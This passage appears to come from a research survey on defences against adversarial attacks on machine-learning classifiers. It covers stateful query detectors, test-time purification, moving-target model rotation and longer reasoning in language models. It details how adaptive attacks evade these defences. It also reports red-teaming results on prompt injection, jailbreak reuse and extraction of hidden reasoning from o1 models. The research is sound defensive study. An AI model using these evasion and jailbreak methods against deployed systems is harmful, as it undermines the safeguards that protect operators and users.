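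Feng and colleagues added this strategy to six existing attacks. Besides Blacklight and PIHA, they tested IIoT-SDA, a defence for malware classifiers on industrial devices that converts program code into an image-like grid. They attacked 100 samples in each test and allowed up to 100,000 queries per sample. The table gives the lowest and highest success rates among the six attacks. CelebA-HQ is a collection of celebrity faces.

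| Defence and data | Without the strategy | With the strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Blacklight, CIFAR-10 | 0% | 81–99% |
| Blacklight, ImageNet | 0% | 38–100% |
| Blacklight, CelebA-HQ | 0% | 73–100% |
| PIHA, CIFAR-10 | 0–29% | 67–99% |
| PIHA, ImageNet | 0–28% | 46–100% |
| PIHA, CelebA-HQ | 0–39% | 70–100% |
| IIoT-SDA, malware | 0–91% | 30–100% |

Feng and colleagues summarise this as a rise from almost 0 to almost 100 per cent, which describes Blacklight better than the others. SurFree, an attack that searches in random directions, already succeeded in 91 per cent of attempts against IIoT-SDA without modification. The experimenters also stopped unmodified attacks at the first rejection, which makes a success rate of zero more likely, although Li and colleagues had reported zero for attackers who carried on. Some combinations remained difficult for attackers. The Boundary attack, for example,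 succeeded in only 38 per cent of attempts against Blacklight on ImageNet. But an attacker can choose the most effective method, and in every row at least one attack reached 99 per cent.

Evasion was also cheap. NES needed roughly 900 queries against an undefended CIFAR-10 classifier and about 1,500 against Blacklight. At typical prices of $1 to $1.50 per thousand queries, the difference is less than a dollar. The largest extra cost Feng and colleagues report is about $18, for an ImageNet attack that used only the classifier's predicted labels.

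Against Chen and colleagues' defence, the attacker didn't need the adaptive strategy and could run the ordinary attacks, changing accounts after each ban. All six attacks succeeded at least 98 per cent of the time, using between 2 and 21 accounts on average. SurFree took 146 queries and three accounts. Attacks had become so efficient since 2019 that a ban after 51 queries no longer hindered the attacker much.

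Feng and colleagues tried several repairs. Making Blacklight also reject images less similar to past queries raised its false-alarm rate from 0.2 to 0.9 per cent, but every attack still succeeded more than 63 per cent of the time. When Blacklight and PIHA ran together, attacks still succeeded 63 to 95 per cent of the time. Feng and colleagues also considered answering suspicious queries with random labels to hide the rejection from the attacker. An attacker might still recognise the random answers from their distribution, and a repeated image could get a wrong label, as under the random version of the memorisation defence.

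They found the same weakness in text classification. TextFooler is an attack that replaces words with synonyms. Blacklight reduced the attack's success rate on a classifier of film reviews from 100 per cent to zero. An adaptive version succeeded 78 per cent of the time, but it altered an average of 20 per cent of the words, which might be enough to change the meaning of some reviews.

### Thresholds and honest users

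A stricter similarity test also rejects more queries from honest users. Suppose a service stores a fingerprint of 50 hashes for each query, as Blacklight does, and is choosing between two thresholds. The match counts below are invented.

| Query | Hashes shared with the closest stored image | Reject above 25 | Reject above 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated holiday photograph | 1 | answered | answered |
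| Unmodified attack | 46 | rejected | rejected |
| Attack that has learned to space its queries | 20 | answered | rejected |
| Second photograph of the same monument | 18 | answered | rejected |
| Next frame from a camera over an empty car park | 44 | rejected | rejected |

No threshold on this one measurement separates honest users from attackers. At the lower threshold, the service catches the adaptive attacker but also rejects the tourist. It rejects the car-park camera at both thresholds, and a threshold high enough to admit the camera would also admit the adaptive attacker.

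In *Query Provenance Analysis*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measured false alarms using frames from 100 randomly chosen YouTube videos of faces, treating each frame as an honest query. Blacklight rejected 31.68 per cent of them and PIHA 23.66 per cent. These rates are far higher than those in the designers' own tests, because test collections contain few near-duplicates. Li and colleagues had tested Blacklight on ordinary photographs from Flickr, where its false-alarm rate was between 0.03 and about 1 per cent, depending on the subject. According to the Blacklight paper, Facebook's moderation systems process 300 million images a day, so even a false-alarm rate of 0.2 per cent would mean 600,000 wrongly rejected images daily.

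Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, give this trade-off a mathematical form. Their simplest model places images on a line, with each natural image scattered around its own whole number. The feature extractor rounds every image to the nearest whole number, and the defence flags a query that rounds to the same number as an earlier one. A false alarm can occur when a natural image strays more than half a unit and lands in a neighbour's interval. The attacker takes a natural image and adds random noise with standard deviation β. If the false-alarm rate is α_fp, the probability of detecting the noisy query, α_det, satisfies

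α_det ≤ 1 − 2(1 − Φ(0.5/β))(1 − α_fp)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The factor 2(1 − Φ(0.5/β)) is the probability that noise pushes an image from the centre of its interval into another one.

With a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, the defence can detect at most 95 per cent of queries when β is 0.25, 69 per cent when β is 0.5 and 39 per cent when β is 1. Raising the false-alarm rate to 10 per cent increases the limit for a β of 0.5 only from 69 to 71 per cent. In this model, the attacker gains much more by spreading out the queries than the defender gains by accepting more false alarms.

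For images with d dimensions, Hooda and colleagues raise the first factor to the power d. This amounts to assuming that a query escapes detection only if it changes interval in every dimension, when one would be enough. Their limit is still valid, but it rules out almost nothing for real images. A second theorem, for more general feature extractors, gives a limit on detection that falls as the attacker's noise grows relative to the typical distance between natural images.

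For more direct evidence, Feng and colleagues tested Blacklight and PIHA on ImageNet and on a large collection of small images, using a million images in most tests. Higher detection rates always came with more false alarms, and the trade-off got worse as the attacker added more noise. But more noise also spaces the queries further apart, which gives the attacker a poorer estimate of the gradient. The results suggest that attackers can usually find a spacing that avoids detection and still gives a useful estimate.

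### Examining whole sequences

The theorems concern whether a single query resembles an earlier one closely enough. A defence might do better by combining many weak resemblances. Li, Zhang and colleagues propose query provenance analysis, which links each new query to the most similar earlier one, unless the two are hardly alike. Over time an attack produces a large connected graph, because each picture is a modified version of an earlier one, while unrelated honest queries mostly stay separate.

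The system scores each graph by adding up the similarities on its links. Suppose an attacker sends 300 queries, each with a similarity of only 0.2 to its nearest predecessor. Blacklight's default threshold is 0.5, so a test of individual queries would flag none of them, but the graph's 299 links add up to about 60. Two identical images from an honest user score only 1. Averaging the similarities would give the honest pair a higher score than the attack, 1 compared with 0.2.

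A statistical test picks out graphs with unusually high scores. A neural network trained on attacks and honest traffic then uses the graphs' shape to filter out false alarms. Without this network, the average false-alarm rate in one set of tests rose from zero to 5.29 per cent. The full method rejected only 0.23 per cent of the YouTube frames.

Feng and colleagues' adaptive strategy succeeded in 4.08 per cent of attempts against query provenance analysis, compared with 77.63 per cent against Blacklight and 87.72 per cent against PIHA. Query provenance analysis did worst on CIFAR-10, where one attack succeeded 20 per cent of the time. On some images that attack needed fewer than ten queries, and the defence examines only graphs of more than 15 queries.

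The researchers also tested unmodified attacks that made up 1 per cent of the traffic. They took this proportion from Rashid and Such's 2023 paper on MalProtect, a stateful defence for malware detectors. Query provenance analysis caught 96 per cent of the attack queries on average, with a false-alarm rate of 0.04 per cent. It needed about 20 queries to detect an attack, while Blacklight and PIHA needed about five.

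The method's designers produced all these figures themselves, and the strongest attack they tried was one that Feng and colleagues had developed against tests of individual queries. An attacker who knew about the graph might try to break it into small pieces or imitate the pattern of a video. Results for stateful defences can also vary greatly between studies. In these tests, Blacklight caught only 7 per cent of SurFree's queries on CIFAR-10, whereas Blacklight's designers had reported 97 per cent under a different set-up.

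The estimate of how long a patient attacker would need also looks optimistic. The system clears its graphs every 24 hours, so an attacker could avoid detection by sending about 20 queries a day. The researchers divide an average attack length of 6,721 queries by 20.2 and get 333 days. But that average includes very slow attacks, such as one on handwritten digits that took nearly 50,000 queries. The SurFree attack needed only 167 queries on CIFAR-10, which would take about eight days at the same rate.

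*Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) reports that Blacklight still detected 95 to 100 per cent of runs by competing attacks, but that a randomised version of the paper's own attack evaded it. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) argues that similarity tests may flag harmless series such as stills from a security camera, and proposes also tracking how the model's class probabilities change from query to query. It describes an existing defence that looks for a run of queries on which the two most likely classes have nearly equal probabilities, a sign that somebody is exploring the decision boundary. That defence would probably not flag near-identical frames of an empty car park if the classifier was confident about every frame.

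## Extra computation on each input

A stateful defence assesses each query by comparing it with earlier ones. An adaptive test-time defence instead does extra computation on the current input and keeps nothing afterwards, unlike a system that carries updated weights forward.

Croce and colleagues divide these defences into two groups. Input purification alters the image to remove whatever an attacker may have added, then passes it to an ordinary classifier. Model adaptation instead alters the classifier's parameters or its activations, the numbers that each layer of a neural network passes to the next. Both can adjust to each image, which adversarial training can't do. Similar methods had helped classifiers cope with naturally degraded images, which gave researchers some reason for optimism.

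### Cleaning the image

Yoon, Hwang and Lee's Adaptive Denoising Purification (2021) cleans images with a generative model. This model has learned from noisy images how to change each pixel so that the picture looks more like a clean photograph. Researchers call the set of suggested changes the score, s(x). The system classifies an image x in four steps:

1. It adds random noise ξ to get a starting point, x₀ = x + ξ. On a scale where colour values run from 0 to 1, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.25. That is about eight times the largest change the attacker may make, so the noise should swamp the attacker's pattern.
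2. It moves the image in the suggested direction ten times, using xᵢ = xᵢ₋₁ + αᵢ₋₁ s(xᵢ₋₁), where α is the size of the step.
3. It repeats the first two steps with fresh noise until it has ten cleaned copies.
4. It runs an ordinary classifier on every copy, averages the class probabilities and chooses the most probable class.

Processing one image takes ten runs of the classifier and 200 of the generative model, because choosing each step size requires a second run. Croce and colleagues found that this took 176 times as long as using the classifier alone.

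The classifier had a robust accuracy of zero without the cleaning. Yoon and colleagues reported 69.71 per cent with it, which would have been higher than the robust accuracy of every unmodified classifier in Croce and colleagues' study.

### Correcting the activations

Chen, Li and Zhang (2021) assumed that an attacker's small change to an input grows as it passes through a network, pushing the activations further from their usual pattern at every layer. Their defence tries to push the activations back towards that pattern.

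Before deployment, engineers record the activations that training images produce and use principal component analysis, which finds the few directions in which data vary most, to describe the usual pattern at each layer. When a new image arrives, the system reduces its activations to those few directions and rebuilds them. Activations that fit the pattern change little, so a large difference between the original and rebuilt versions suggests tampering. The system adds a correction uᵢ to the output of each layer i and adjusts all the corrections together by gradient descent to reduce the differences. It classifies the image with the corrections in place, then computes new ones for the next image.

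Chen, Li and Zhang reported a robust accuracy of only 11 per cent at the usual CIFAR-10 limit of 8. Their best result was 50 per cent at a limit of 2.

### Nine defences tested again

Croce and colleagues re-tested these two defences and seven others on CIFAR-10, using the limit of 8 for all except Chen, Li and Zhang's. They gave the attacker white-box access to the whole system, including any extra networks. The table orders the defences by how much each changed the robust accuracy of the classifier it protected.

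| Defence | What it alters | Time per image | Claimed | Re-measured | Unmodified model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hwang and colleagues (AID-purifier) | image | 40× | 52.65% | 43.8% | 49.3% |
| Wu, Pan and colleagues | image | 46× | 65.70% | 61.0% | 63.0% |
| Kang and colleagues (SODEF) | activations | 2× | 57.76% | 52.2% | 53.9% |
| Mao and colleagues | image | 407× | 63.83% | 58.4% | 59.4% |
| Alfarra and colleagues | image | 8× | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% |
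| Shi and colleagues | image | 518× | 51.02% | 3.7% | 0.0% |
| Qian and colleagues | image | 4× | 65.07% | 12.6% | 7.7% |
| Chen, Li and Zhang (limit of 2) | activations | 59× | 50% | 5.6% | 0.0% |
| Yoon and colleagues | image | 176× | 69.71% | 33.7% | 0.0% |

Every claimed figure was too high, and four of the nine defences weakened their classifier. Five of the nine protected a classifier that was already robust, and none of those five improved it. Three of the four harmful results were losses of only one or two points, or ten to twenty images in a test of 1,000, so it is safer to conclude that those defences didn't help than that they did harm. AID-purifier's loss of 5.5 points is stronger evidence of harm.

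The four defences that raised robust accuracy started from classifiers that had almost none. Yoon and colleagues' method gained by far the most, so the cleaning does remove some attacks. But Kang and colleagues' unmodified classifier, which was adversarially trained, reached 53.9 per cent robust accuracy in a single pass.

A defence can do damage by turning correct answers into mistakes. Wu, Pan and colleagues' method changes the image to increase the classifier's loss summed over all classes. They expected this to weaken wrong answers more than right ones, but Croce and colleagues point out that it can push a correctly classified image over the decision boundary if the attacker has already moved it close.

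### Why the first tests misled

An attacker using gradients against one of these systems has to calculate how a change to the original image would affect the final answer, after all the cleaning or correcting. Some of the operations have no usable gradient, and in a long chain of steps the gradient can shrink almost to zero or become enormous. The attack then stalls, and the experimenters may mistake its failure for robustness.

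Attackers can get round this by approximating the gradient, a technique called backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). They run the real defence to get its answer, but when they calculate the gradient they replace the part that is hard to differentiate with something simpler. The simplest option is to assume the cleaned image is the same as the original.

Chen, Li and Zhang had argued that an attack tailored to their defence was infeasible, partly because it was hard to calculate a gradient through the optimisation. Croce and colleagues avoided that calculation by letting the system finish its corrections, treating these as constants, and taking the gradient of the final classification only. They rebuilt the defence themselves and repeated the original test, which used images designed to fool the unprotected classifier. The defence scored 34.5 per cent on that test, 9.5 per cent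 against the approximate gradient, and 5.6 per cent against a stronger version of gradient descent.

Shi and colleagues' defence needed a different approximation. It cleans an image by reducing the disagreement between the classifier's outputs on two altered copies, which produces a series of intermediate images. Croce and colleagues averaged the gradients over these intermediate images so that the attack pushed all of them towards a mistake. After 1,000 steps, robust accuracy fell from the reported 51.02 per cent to 3.7 per cent. In the original results, a one-step attack had often done better than a multi-step one, which was a sign that the multi-step attack wasn't working properly.

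Randomness causes a separate problem, because if a defence adds fresh noise each time, a gradient from one run may mostly reflect that run's noise. Attackers can address this with expectation over transformation (EoT), which means running the defence many times on the same image and averaging the gradients. Wu, Pan and colleagues had tested their own defence with a tailored attack that ignored the random starting point. Yoon and colleagues had averaged over the noise, but with an approximate gradient that treated the cleaning as if it did nothing. Croce and colleagues saw no need for this approximation, because the cleaning consists only of running networks, and anyone with their parameters can calculate the gradients. They averaged these gradients over 200 runs at each of ten steps and cut robust accuracy to less than half the claimed figure.

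Several teams also made a mistake when testing transfer attacks, in which they attacked the unmodified classifier and tried the resulting images on the defended one. They used AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks that by default returns the original image if it fails to find an adversarial example. It often fails against a robust classifier, so most of the images in these tests were unaltered. When Croce and colleagues transferred AutoAttack's output to Kang and colleagues' defence, they measured a robust accuracy of 60.9 per cent. The figure fell to 52.2 per cent when they instead used the most damaging change found for each image, even if it hadn't fooled the unmodified classifier.

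Alfarra and colleagues' defence can hide a classifier's weaknesses without removing them. It changes each image to make the classifier more confident in the label it has already chosen. This almost never changes the label, but it makes the confidence scores nearly useless to an attacker who needs to know whether a small change has brought the image closer to a mistake. Croce and colleagues tested the defence with RayS, an attack that relies only on labels, and allowed 10,000 queries. Robust accuracy was 66.6 per cent both with and without the defence.

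### Advice for testing, and the remaining case for the approach

RobustBench, a public ranking of robust classifiers, excludes models that optimise during inference, so designers of these defences have had to create their own tests. Croce and colleagues advise them to start by transferring attacks from the unmodified classifier and from other models, including changes that failed to fool the source model. Next, they recommend black-box attacks, some using scores and some using only labels, to check that the defence does better than the unmodified classifier. They then recommend gradient attacks on the whole system, with several loss functions and restarts. If these fail, the tester should try different approximate gradients, and should average over any randomness or fix it at each step. Finally, the tester must design an adaptive attack. If it does worse than a generic attack, it is probably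 badly designed.

They still consider the approach promising, and say their results don't rule out large gains from future defences. They ask researchers to report any gain alongside the extra computation it requires, and suggest that this computation could become an advantage if it forced attackers to use even more.

That advantage would be limited if the attacker could reuse the result of a search, because the attacker would search only once while the operator runs the extra computation on every query, including those from honest users. Yoon and colleagues' system keeps nothing between images, so it is a fixed model despite its random noise. When Croce and colleagues submitted the same altered images to it five times, its accuracy stayed close to 33.7 per cent, with a standard deviation of about half a percentage point.

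An attacker who only wants to find a mistake and repeat it wouldn't need gradients. The same system classified 86.9 per cent of unaltered test images correctly, so an attacker trying ordinary photographs would find an error after about eight on average. Chen, Li and Zhang's defence, as Croce and colleagues rebuilt it, was 89.1 per cent accurate on ordinary images, so finding an error would take about nine.

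Mao and colleagues' defence is a partial exception. It cleans an image partly by comparing it with others, which the published code takes from the same batch of queries. The model's output for one image can therefore depend on the rest of the batch, but an attacker who submits the whole batch can control that too.

### Diffusion models and cheaper defences

More recent purification methods use diffusion models, image generators that learn to remove noise in many small steps. Nie and colleagues introduced one such method, DiffPure, in 2022. Lucas and colleagues found that its robust accuracy can depend heavily on whether the system reuses its noise. A single accuracy figure for this kind of purifier is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the system generated the noise and how the attack dealt with it.

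Other researchers have tried to avoid the extra cost. Singh, Sabanayagam and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Feature Inference*, alter only the last layer of a trained classifier. This layer multiplies the features that the earlier layers have extracted from an image by a set of weights, βc, for each class c. Singh and colleagues find the main directions in which the features of the training images vary. They give each direction uᵢ a robustness score for each class,

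λᵢ (βcᵀuᵢ)²

where λᵢ measures how much the features vary in that direction and βcᵀuᵢ how much the class depends on it. They keep the directions with the highest scores and remove the rest from the weights. Suppose a class depends heavily on a direction in which ordinary images hardly differ, with λ = 0.1 and βᵀu = 1. Its score is 0.1. A direction with λ = 4 and βᵀu = 0.5 scores 1, so the method would keep it first. Once a direction is gone from the weights, an attacker who pushes the features that way no longer affects the answer.

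Singh and colleagues report consistent gains on four image collections. Their method is a static defence added after training, although they call it a test-time defence. They do the whole calculation once, from training data, and the altered classifier takes no longer to run than the original.

*Dashed Line Defense* (Fu, Guo and Luo, 2026) alters only the scores that a service returns. Many black-box attacks try to lower the margin, which is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. They make a small random change to the input, keep it if the margin falls, and repeat until the margin drops below zero and the label changes. The defence reports a false margin without changing the label. It divides the possible margins into intervals of length 6, and each interval into 50 bands that alternate between two formulas. For a true margin ℓ between 0 and 6, it reports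 1.8 + 0.7ℓ or 1.8 − 0.3ℓ, depending on the band.

The following margins, calculated from these formulas, show how an attack gets stuck.

| Image | True margin | Reported margin |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's current image | 2.94 | 3.858 |
| Slightly better image | 2.82 | 0.954 |
| Better still | 2.70 | 3.690 |
| Better again | 2.58 | 1.026 |
| Much worse image | 5.70 | 0.090 |

The attacker moves from the first image to the second, then rejects the third and fourth because their reported margins are higher. The attacker would accept the last image, although it is much further from fooling the classifier.

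Fu and colleagues tested the defence on 1,000 ImageNet photographs that the classifier had labelled correctly. They used Square Attack, which they describe as the strongest attack of this type, and allowed it 2,500 queries per image. On one classifier, the defence raised accuracy under the ordinary attack from 1.6 to 72.3 per cent. They also tried three adaptive versions of the attack. The most effective, which sometimes accepts an apparently worse image to escape traps, reduced accuracy to 60.9 per cent. Accuracy fell to 53.1 per cent at worst with an older defence that adds random noise to the image, and to 36.8 per cent with one that distorts the margin with a smooth wave.

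The formulas have a weakness that none of these attacks exploits. The first formula always gives at least 1.8 and the second never gives more than 1.8, so the reported margin reveals which one the system used. An attacker who knows the settings can then recover the true margin. For example, a reported margin of 0.954 must come from the second formula, so the true margin is (1.8 − 0.954) / 0.3 = 2.82. The defence therefore depends on keeping its settings secret, but an attacker might be able to estimate them from jumps in the reported margin.

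Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the defence neither helps nor harms against attacks that use only labels. Because it changes no labels, it corrects none of the model's existing mistakes, and an attacker can still find and repeat them with the test-set attack.

### Longer reasoning in language models

Some language models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and an operator can make them reason for longer. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, tested whether this helps against attacks on OpenAI's early reasoning models o1-preview and o1-mini. They didn't train the models against the attacks or tell them what to expect. They present this as an advantage over image purification and similar methods, whose designers need some idea of the changes an attacker will make.

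In one set of tests, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore a marked section of the prompt. The attacker controlled that section and wanted a particular wrong answer, such as 42 or the correct answer plus one. One attack filled the section with example problems answered in that wrong way. The attack succeeded more often with more examples, but for any number of examples its success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. Longer reasoning also stopped most attacks that hid instructions in a web page. In a few cases, a little more reasoning helped the attacker at first, possibly because the model needed some computation to follow the attacker's pattern.

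The benefit of longer reasoning largely disappeared when the rule was unclear. Zaremba and colleagues gave an attacking program a list of harmful requests and up to 25 attempts to obtain relevant information. It usually succeeded within a few attempts, however long the model reasoned. Often it removed the harmful intent from the request and asked for general information on the same subject, which the model's rules may well have allowed. More reasoning can help a model apply its rules, but it won't block a request that those rules allow.

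In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) found much the same pattern in 12 openly available models. They controlled the length of the reasoning by cutting it off at a limit, or by adding the word "Wait" if the model stopped too early. As the limit rose from 100 to 16,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), one model, QwQ-32B, went from ignoring about 35 per cent of planted instructions to ignoring about 75 per cent, and from protecting a secret in its prompt about 60 per cent of the time to about 80 per cent. But longer reasoning made little difference to how often the models refused harmful requests. The attacks were fairly simple, so these figures may overstate how well the defence works.

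Attacks that use altered images are harder to defend against in this way. Zaremba and colleagues tested a version of o1 that accepts images on Attack-Bard, a set of 200 photographs altered to fool Google's Bard chatbot. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) reports that the longest reasoning shown reduced the attack's success rate only from 46 to 39 per cent. McDonald and colleagues argue that reasoning can't help much if the altered image has already corrupted the information the model reasons about. In their own test with a photograph of a weevil, an ordinary model wrote that the insect's snout was absent and misidentified it. After adversarial training of the part that processes images, the model mentioned the snout 28 times and answered correctly.

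McDonald and colleagues tested this explanation with white-box attacks on three related models. Each model had to name an object's shape, colour or texture, and an attacker altered the image to force a wrong answer. As a defence, the prompt included a true description of the object and an instruction to trust it over the image. Repeating the description lengthened the prompt and so increased the computation. When the attacker could change colour values by up to a quarter of their range, five copies of the description raised the average number of steps needed for a successful attack from 6.2 to 7.4 in a model without adversarial training, and from 25.4 to 63.2 in the model with the most adversarial training. In the latter model, one copy alone raised it to 50.8. An attacker who completes the longer search can still reuse the image.

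### Attacks on the reasoning itself

Attackers can also target the reasoning itself. Zaremba and colleagues found a prompt that made o1-mini reason less, which left it more vulnerable. Operators can watch for unusually short reasoning. Unusually long reasoning is harder to fix by adding computation, because attacks tended to succeed more often when a model reasoned for far longer than usual at a given setting. The model seemed to get stuck in unproductive loops, which an attacker might learn to cause deliberately.

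If users can read the reasoning, more of it can make a leak more likely. Wu and colleagues point out that if every token has at least a probability p of revealing something harmful, the chance of a leak within L tokens is at least

1 − (1 − p)^L

If the minimum risk per token is p = 0.0001, the minimum risk over the whole reasoning is about 1 per cent for 100 tokens and 80 per cent for 16,000. Assuming a constant minimum risk is crude, but the experiments showed a similar trend. One model's success in keeping the prompt's secrets out of its reasoning fell by roughly 60 per cent as the reasoning grew longer. Hiding the reasoning gives only partial protection. In a public competition, participants got o1-preview and o1-mini to reveal hidden reasoning at least ten times each, in fewer than 8,000 attempts. A model that can use other software while it reasons may also take a harmful action before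 it gives any answer.

A language model that reasons for longer is still a fixed model if its weights and settings stay the same and it keeps nothing from other conversations. An attacker whose jailbreak works only occasionally can therefore resubmit it until it succeeds.

Some evidence on reuse comes from Zaremba and colleagues, who asked 40 people to find prompts that made o1-preview break its rules at five levels of reasoning. The testers needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest level and 22.6 at the highest. As with a lower error rate, this increase helps mainly if the operator limits attempts. The researchers then tried 20 successful prompts from each level at the other four. At the lowest level, 36 per cent of the prompts from other levels worked, compared with 19 per cent at the highest. Most prompts therefore failed after a change of level, even when the new level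 involved less reasoning. The researchers did not retest the prompts at their original level, so it is unclear how many would have failed on a second attempt even without the change.

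## Rotating and replacing models

A moving-target defence keeps changing which model answers, rather than doing more computation on each input. The aim is to make what an attacker learns about one model less useful. Some versions choose at random from a fixed set of models, while others train new models and retire the old ones.

### Moving targets in computer security

The idea comes from network and software security. *Morphence-2.0* (Amich, Kaboudi and Eshete, 2022) gives address-space layout randomisation as an example. Many attacks on software use a bug to redirect a running program to code the attacker has chosen, so the attacker needs to know where that code is in memory. If a program always occupies the same addresses, an attacker can work them out on their own computer and use them against everyone who runs it. With randomisation, the operating system typically picks new positions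 for the program's main regions, such as its stack and shared libraries, each time the program starts. A wrong guess usually crashes the program. An attacker who manages to read one address inside a library can calculate the others, because the library moves as a block, but they may have to find a new address after the program restarts.

*Cyber Resilience in Next-Generation Networks* (2025) describes moving-target defence in general as leaving the bug in place but making the information needed to exploit it expire, since each reconfiguration effectively resets what the attacker knows. That is roughly true of memory addresses, because an old address is little help in finding a new one. It is much less true of classifiers, because two models trained for the same task often make the same mistakes, so some of the attacker's knowledge remains useful after the change.

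### How much transfer costs the defender

Suppose a service has n models and picks one with equal probability for each query. An attacker has an image that fools one of them, and it fools each of the others with probability t. The chance that it fools the model the service picks is

(1 + (n − 1)t) / n

| Transfer t | 4 models | 20 models | All models replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 5% | 0% |
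| 0.2 | 40% | 24% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 62.5% | 52.5% | 50% |
| 0.8 | 85% | 81% | 80% |

The last column assumes that the operator retires every model and that the image fools each new one with the same probability t. Adding models to the pool brings the attacker's success rate down towards t but never below it. At a transfer rate of 0.8, neither enlarging the pool nor replacing every model helps much.

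The two approaches differ more if the attacker can keep trying. A service that always picks from the same pool with the same odds is a fixed random model, so Goodfellow's 50 per cent floor applies to it. An image with a 25 per cent chance of success has a 94 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in ten submissions. Replacing the pool changes those odds, and the service is then a fixed model only between replacements.

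### MTDeep: choosing among a few networks

Sengupta, Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2017), in *MTDeep*, set the odds of choosing each network by solving a game. The defender moves first by announcing the odds. The attacker sees them and chooses the most damaging attack from a known list. The defender wants to maximise

α × (accuracy under that attack) + (1 − α) × (accuracy on ordinary images)

where α is the probability that a user is an attacker. If α is zero, the solution is always to use the most accurate network. As α rises, it becomes worthwhile to mix in others.

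Sengupta and colleagues trained a convolutional network (CNN), a multilayer perceptron (MLP) and a hierarchical recurrent network (HRNN) on handwritten digits from MNIST. They then used the fast gradient sign method to make one attack for each network. The table shows how often each attack caused an error. The last two columns are averages of the others, weighted by the probability of choosing each network.

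| Attack made for | CNN | MLP | HRNN | Equal odds | MTDeep's odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 88% | 64% | 64% | 72% | 71% |
| MLP | 52% | 98% | 76% | 75% | 71% |
| HRNN | 25% | 62% | 90% | 59% | 71% |

When every user is an attacker, MTDeep picks the CNN 27.4 per cent of the time, the MLP 6.1 per cent and the HRNN 66.5 per cent. These odds make the three attacks equally effective, so knowing the odds doesn't help the attacker. The best any single network can guarantee is an error rate of 88 per cent, which MTDeep lowers to 71 per cent. The gain isn't larger because attacks transfer between networks, and even those built from quite different components shared many mistakes.

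The ImageNet experiment used six well-known networks and universal perturbations, which are single patterns that fool a given network on most of the images an attacker adds them to. MTDeep's accuracy under attack was 42 per cent, while no single network had a worst-case accuracy above 22 per cent.

The researchers also repeated the MNIST test with adversarially trained networks and a stronger attack. The paper gives an error rate of about 24 per cent for MTDeep and 20 per cent for the CNN alone. The MTDeep figure is probably a mistake, because the optimal odds can't do worse than always choosing the CNN, and 24 per cent is close to the result for equal odds. Based on the paper's error rates, the best mix would use the CNN about 60 per cent of the time and the MLP otherwise, for an error rate of 16 per cent. Even that figure is uncertain, because the researchers tried the stronger attack on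 only 20 images.

A more serious problem is that every attack on the list targeted one network at a time. The game's guarantee doesn't cover an image designed to fool all the networks at once, like those Liu and colleagues made.

### fMTD: training new models on the device

Song, Yan and Tan (2019), in *Moving Target Defense for Embedded Deep Visual Sensing against Adversarial Examples*, criticise MTDeep for relying on a few models that the attacker is assumed to know. Their own concern is mainly driver-assistance systems. If a manufacturer installs the same road-sign classifier in every car, an attacker can buy one car, extract the classifier and design stickers that fool them all. Song and colleagues assume that the attacker has already stolen the factory model and its training data. Their defence, fMTD, therefore has each car make its own models:

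1. The car copies the factory model and adds random noise to its weights.
2. It retrains the copy on the original data until accuracy on a separate set of images stops improving.
3. It repeats these steps to get a set of models, 20 by default.
4. It classifies each image with every model, takes the most common answer and raises an alarm if the models disagree too much.

Training from a noisy copy takes 11 to 18 passes through the data, compared with 22 to 44 from scratch. Making 20 road-sign models took about 45 minutes on an Nvidia board for embedded systems. A car could do this after each factory update or whenever its computer is idle, such as overnight while charging. Each new model could replace the oldest. An attacker would need physical access to that car to steal its models, and Song and colleagues argue that someone with such access would have more direct ways to do harm.

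They tested the defence with the Carlini–Wagner attack, which looks for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong label. Every altered image fooled the factory model, but the success rate against a separately trained model of the same design was 6.7 per cent for MNIST, 17.3 per cent for CIFAR-10 and 7.2 per cent for German road signs. With the best noise settings, voting among the models gave the correct answer for 98 per cent of the altered CIFAR-10 images and road signs. Three models detected about half of the attacks, and 20 detected more than 90 per cent.

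Ordinary inputs can also make the models disagree. At its most sensitive setting, the alarm went off for more than 20 per cent of ordinary CIFAR-10 images. For road signs, Song and colleagues found a setting at which the car would ask the driver to identify one ordinary sign in 25. At that setting, accuracy was above 99 per cent when there was no attack, and the defence stopped nearly all attacks. These results depend on the driver always answering correctly, and presumably in time.

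Running 20 models on every image is slow, so a faster version ran three first and added more only if those disagreed. This cut processing time by up to four fifths, but at a false-alarm rate of 4 per cent, the share of attacks stopped fell by 2.2 percentage points.

Song and colleagues tested their defence against weaker attacks than the threat they describe. They mostly used the mildest setting of the attack, although their own measurements show that larger changes transfer more often, and they built every attack on the factory model. An attacker with that model, the training data and the procedure for making the copies could make 20 noisy copies and look for a change that fools most of them. These wouldn't match the copies in the car exactly, but they would be made the same way.

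### Morphence: replacing the pool on a schedule

Morphence, which first appeared in 2021, replaces its models after a set number of queries. Amich and colleagues make ten copies of a base model and add noise to their weights. They retrain each copy on differently shifted or rotated images so that the copies make different mistakes, then give some of them adversarial training. The first version returns the most confident model's answer. Version 2.0 first checks whether an input looks unlike the training data. It sends suspicious inputs to the adversarially trained models and the rest to the others, which are more accurate on ordinary images.

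The experiments used five pools in turn, each for 1,000 queries. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10. Both versions of Morphence had nine adversarially trained models in each pool.

| Attack | Undefended | Adversarial training | Morphence | Morphence-2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6% | 75.4% | 82.7% | 83.3% |
| Fast gradient sign | 20.0% | 36.6% | 38.8% | 46.8% |
| Projected gradient descent | 10.1% | 14.5% | 10.3% | 28.2% |
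| Carlini–Wagner | 1.3% | 1.3% | 40.9% | 45.1% |
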